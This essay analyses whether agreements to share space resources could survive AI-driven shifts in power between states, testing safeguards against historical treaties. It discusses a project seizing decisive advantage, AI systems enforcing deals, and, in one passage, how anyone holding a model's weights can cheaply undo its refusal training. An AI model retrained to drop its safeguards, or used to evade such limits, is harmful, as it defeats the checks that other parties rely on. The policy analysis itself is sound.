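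### Why power could shift and space become valuable

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to do researchers' work could bring a century of technological progress in under a decade. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. They estimate that the research effort AI systems could supply is growing about 25-fold a year, as they become more capable and companies run more of them. This growth adds little to total research effort while AI does little research, but once AI contributes as much as people do, the total would grow at close to the AI rate.

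They estimate that making a century's progress in ten years would take roughly a thousandfold rise in research effort, or ten thousandfold to allow for experiments and equipment that AI cannot speed up. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches human effort, which gives a ten-millionfold rise over the decade. That is about a thousand times the higher requirement, but the calculation assumes that AI will reach human level at research and that adding computing power will keep having the same effect as adding researchers.

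Robots could build factories that make more robots, and demand for energy and materials would rise sharply. Earth intercepts only about half a billionth of the Sun's output, and asteroids hold large amounts of materials that are scarce on Earth. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the first country to exploit these resources with Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology. A country or company with a temporary lead could use space resources to outgrow its rivals without attacking them.

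*3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, illustrates how much a head start could matter with a hypothetical company that builds solar collectors from asteroid material and uses their power to build more. If the company invested $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need about $40 billion to catch up. The construction times are rough estimates, which some commenters thought too short and others too long.

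Evidence from 2026 supports the first steps of this argument better than the later ones. In March 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that the length of machine-learning tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), by the research group METR, put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and later estimates by others were nearer four months. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February, though its own models made the ratings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents unpublished research questions from two papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This evidence doesn't show that AI is speeding up technology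 as a whole, and it doesn't cover industry in space.

It is also uncertain whether a lead in AI could become a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough to dominate all rivals. Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leader would first have to reduce the potential harm from its rivals' retaliation to a level it could accept. That would require several difficult technical achievements at once.

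### The case for an early deal

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (March 2026) makes the case for agreeing to share future resources before anyone knows who will win. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at most intellectual work. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. They could agree now to take 5,000 each instead.

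The gamble also gives each side about 5,000 units on average, so the deal helps only governments that dislike risk. Forethought assumes log utility, under which every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. On that scale, 10,000 units score 4 and one unit scores 0, so an even chance of either scores 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. The deal gives each side 5,000 units, fifty times as much.

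The gain from a deal shrinks as one side becomes more likely to win. Under the same assumptions, a side with probability p of winning will accept no less than 10^(4p) units. The gain is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides receive their minimum.

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least the other side would accept | Gain from a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
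| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

Both sides gain from an equal split until the leader's chance of winning passes about 92.5 per cent. Delay reduces the gain from an agreement even if nobody knows which side the delay will favour. If the odds are even today and next year's news makes either side a 90 per cent favourite, the gain falls from 9,800 units to about 6,000. Forethought shows that the gain falls on average from any starting odds. The side that is behind has more reason to hurry and may have to offer the leader a larger share to get it to sign early.

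The argument depends heavily on log utility. A government that valued its last unit as much as its first would be indifferent between the gamble and the deal, and one that cared mainly about beating its rival might prefer to gamble. Both sides must also agree on the odds. If each thought its own chance was 95 per cent, they would together demand more than 12,600 units when only 10,000 were available. Russia and Japan disagreed in this way before their war of 1904. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) similarly suggests that governments' incentives to sign may depend sensitively on the gap in AI capabilities between the leading state and the next.

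The Antarctic Treaty is the best historical support for reaching a space agreement early. Its signatories froze territorial claims in 1959, when nobody knew what the continent's minerals were worth, and none has withdrawn.

### Why the winner might break it

Forethought itself raises the main objection, which is that once one side is confident it could take most of the resources, it gains by defecting, and the threat of sanctions or a damaged reputation no longer restrains it. In the breaking condition given earlier, the stake and the stronger side's chance of winning rise while the penalty falls.

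Patell and Guest explain why a state that became dominant would face a smaller penalty for breaking its promise. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival, especially if their country gains. Other states punish a broken promise in their later dealings with the offender, but a dominant state might no longer need their cooperation. Patell and Guest think some penalty would remain, since ruling the world as a tyrant is less attractive than leading it, but probably too little to make the promise believable. A change of government can also end an agreement. President Clinton tried to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and his successor withdrew from it.

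Log utility offers some protection. A side that holds 5,000 units under the deal would raise its score only from 3.7 to 4 by taking everything, and would risk falling to 1 unit if it failed. Trying would be worthwhile only if its chance of success were above 92.5 per cent. So the deal might survive a moderate lead, but a lead that made success nearly certain would endanger it.

The agreement would also be less likely to hold because the winner would have to share after it had won. By then, the loser would have even less left to withhold than Britain had after handing over Hong Kong, or Pakistan after giving up the eastern rivers of the Indus system.

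Panama is the best counterexample, since the United States handed over a canal it could easily have kept. But the United States mainly wanted passage for its ships, which it retained, and the canal was never worth as much as dominating every rival.

Patell and Guest worry that a rival expecting the winner of the AI race to break the agreement might go to war to stop the United States from gaining the advantage. They add that a rival may doubt that such an advantage is possible, or that the United States would gain it or use it to destroy other countries. A rival with those doubts might need only modest reassurance. If it also expected to catch up eventually, the promise would have to last only until then.

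### Whether rules made now would matter

Some researchers who want better space rules doubt that the rules would matter after transformative AI. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that they matter mostly if nobody has already gained control on Earth. A group that controlled Earth could write its own rules for space. One commenter suggested that economic growth on Earth could give one country a decisive advantage even without space resources. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how the first project to build AGI might seize space resources and block everyone else, though it calls this speculative and dependent on how fast and how concentrated AI progress is.

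MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that if seizing resources clearly broke international law, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could. The history gives this limited support. Germany clearly broke two treaties when it sent troops into the Rhineland in 1936, and the League of Nations' Council said so, but no country intervened. A clear rule probably helps only if some country is able and willing to enforce it.

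MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue that early rules set precedents, and note that the last major space agreement has lasted nearly sixty years. Decisions about asteroid mining could become the starting point for much larger claims. Ezell, who studies long-term space futures, suggests that early space rules could also test arrangements that governments might later apply to AI.

One response to the uncertainty is to delay large-scale extraction and settlement, which Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) recommends because people may later understand the choices better. 80,000 Hours objects that serious delay may need more agreement than governments can reach, because companies want the profits and armed forces fear falling behind. It proposes deciding in advance how to allocate property and settle disputes.

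The other response is to make the rules conditional. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest limits that would start only when the space economy reaches 1 per cent of the size of Earth's, or when an intelligence explosion begins, meaning a period in which AI rapidly improves AI. Governments would then give up little by signing now.

Past conditional promises worked when outsiders could see whether the condition had been met. Britain's 1894 treaty with Japan was conditional on Japan's new legal codes, and it took effect the year after the civil code did. But Britain and the United States promised to give up their courts in China once they themselves judged Chinese law good enough, and they kept the courts until 1943. The Moon Agreement's promise of an international system for lunar mining was also conditional, but no leading space power joined.

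A trigger based on the size of the space economy would depend on what statisticians counted as part of it. A trigger based on AI progress would be harder to check. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that an intelligence explosion starts when AI does half the work of machine-learning researchers. At present, most of the evidence for that would come from AI companies, which the rule would also restrict.

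### Testing the safeguards against past agreements

Forethought's first proposal is balanced growth, in which the two powers grow in proportion so that neither gains a decisive lead and each can retaliate against small breaches. This works only if each power can see what the other is doing, no single breach is decisive, and both care about future cooperation. The American and Soviet limits on nuclear forces worked in much the same way.

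The Washington Naval Treaty fixed the ratio of battleship tonnage among the major navies. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so no country could gain a decisive lead quickly. Japan still left the treaty, largely because its navy resented its lower ratio. A space agreement with unequal shares could cause the same resentment, while equal shares would appeal to the leader only if the odds did not favor it too heavily.

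Detecting a breach also does not ensure a response. Germany openly announced its new army and air force in 1935, and France and Britain did not retaliate. Breaches in space might be harder to detect. Forethought concedes that a country could amass the key technologies in secret, and the forum post gives about a 20 per cent chance that someone could disguise a huge array of solar collectors as a mining operation, though not for long. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty partly addressed hidden progress by restricting large radars, which took years to build. Limits on large launch sites or lunar factories might serve the same purpose.

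Forethought suggests that a first deal could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about twenty years, with a commitment to negotiate the rest later. It acknowledges that whichever side was stronger by then would get better terms. Agreements between the United States and Native nations followed that pattern, with wording that grew steadily harsher from the 1820s as American power increased. Japan benefited from renegotiation, regaining control of its tariffs in 1911, but its power was rising. Negotiating in stages may keep the two sides talking, but it does little for the side that has fallen behind, which the early deal was meant to protect.

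A fixed end date makes signing less risky, but Forethought warns that both sides may race to be strong when it arrives. This happened to some extent before 1936, the first year the naval treaty could end. Observers in 1934 expected Congress to approve new warships partly because Japan was preparing to ask for parity. New START expired in 2026 with no successor.

The more encouraging example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its members began under interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* reports that the temporary terms helped persuade other countries to join the United States, which had its own reasons to share because it wanted a victory in the space race with the Soviet Union.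 But no member could have dominated the others by leaving, so Intelsat is a weak test of whether a deal over decisive power would hold.

Fixed expiry dates may work badly during a fast shift in power, since a twenty-year term could outlast the whole transition. *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that a law could instead expire after a set amount of computation worldwide, so it would come up for review sooner if AI progress sped up. Governments would then need a reliable count of the world's computing, which they do not have.

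The agreements that outlasted large shifts in power required little of the stronger side. The United States kept the limits on Great Lakes warships after it had overtaken Britain, because it could threaten Canada by land. A similarly undemanding space rule might require international agreement before anyone claimed resources beyond the solar system. Forethought thinks a new treaty could include such a clause without much resistance.

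A promise that requires little of a country when it is made can later require it to give up something valuable. The United States stopped keeping miners out of the Black Hills the year after an expedition found gold there. If the forecasts about space are right, many modest rules would fail in the same way, just when they began to matter. A rule might do better if it left the leader most of the gains. In Forethought's example, even a party with a 95 per cent chance of winning would accept about 63 per cent of the resources.

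Forethought's most ambitious idea is for each power to authorize AI systems to enforce the deal. The systems could automatically retaliate against cheating by the other side, or damage their own side if it cheated. The two powers could also build a joint military force that AI systems would control and neither side could command.

No historical agreement had anything like this, but the Medicine Lodge treaty of 1867 shows a weakness in relying on a party to bind itself. The United States agreed not to take tribal land without the signatures of three-fourths of the men, but its own Supreme Court later let Congress override the rule.

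A country that controlled its own enforcement system could cause a similar problem by retraining it. Patell and Guest note that anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, can cheaply undo training that makes it refuse certain requests. A rival would also have to check that the country had no secret AI systems and that each new system kept the restrictions of the last. Patell and Guest think that getting AI to refuse requests reliably is still an unsolved problem.

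The limits might be harder to reverse if they were built into computer chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) judges that some hardware guarantees of a balance of power would be relatively feasible, but that a state that expected to pull ahead would give up a great deal by accepting them. That state would therefore be the hardest to persuade.

The Locarno Pact is the nearest precedent for an outside enforcer, but when Germany broke it in 1936, one guarantor, Italy, was at war in Ethiopia and the other, Britain, was unwilling to fight. An AI-run force would have the advantage of not being tied up in a colonial war, but both powers would have to trust its design, and control of it would be extremely valuable. Forethought is "more hopeful than not" that some mix of these mechanisms could work, though it thinks leaders may find them too strange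 to adopt.

Patell and Guest suggest another safeguard, in which the leading country places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its word. The Allies had a similar safeguard while their troops occupied part of the Rhineland, but they ended the occupation five years early. Escrow works only while somebody else holds assets that the leader still values, and a country that had grown thousands of times richer might not mind losing them.

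### Where the comparison breaks down

The forecast shift is much faster and larger than any in the historical record. American output grew roughly sixfold relative to Britain's over nine decades, and China's about eightfold over three. In Forethought's example, two powers that start equal reach a ratio of ten thousand to one, perhaps within a few years. Pakistan's case against India over the Indus began in 2016, and the court was still ruling on it in 2026. A dispute over space that moved that slowly could end long after the outcome there was settled. In past shifts, governments also had time to adjust terms step by step, as Canada and the United States did on the Great Lakes.

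Most of the broken agreements also protected something that one party already held and resisted losing. Nobody owns the asteroids. A country that took them first would face no army there and might leave its rivals no poorer in absolute terms, so they would have a weaker grievance and less reason to act. But it is also easier for governments to agree on how to divide resources that none of them yet has than it was for Britain to give up Hong Kong.

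Treaties bind states, but companies may reach resources in space first. In a study summarised by the Bennett School of Public Policy, Terzi and Marcuzzi compare SpaceX to the chartered trading companies. They find that governments that come to depend on such firms tend to reform their governance only after a crisis. *AGI and World Government* argues more confidently that a government could take control of a company that was becoming too powerful. Rival states may not distinguish between a country's companies and its government. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers saw Google DeepMind's Go-playing program as a sign of American state power.

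Finally, the ten abandoned agreements and four more durable ones can show that a safeguard has failed before, but they are too few to show how often it would fail. None involved a party close to dominating every rival. They are also a poor guide to AI-run enforcement, which nobody has tried. The closest precedent for sharing unclaimed territory is Antarctica, where nobody has yet found minerals worth extracting.
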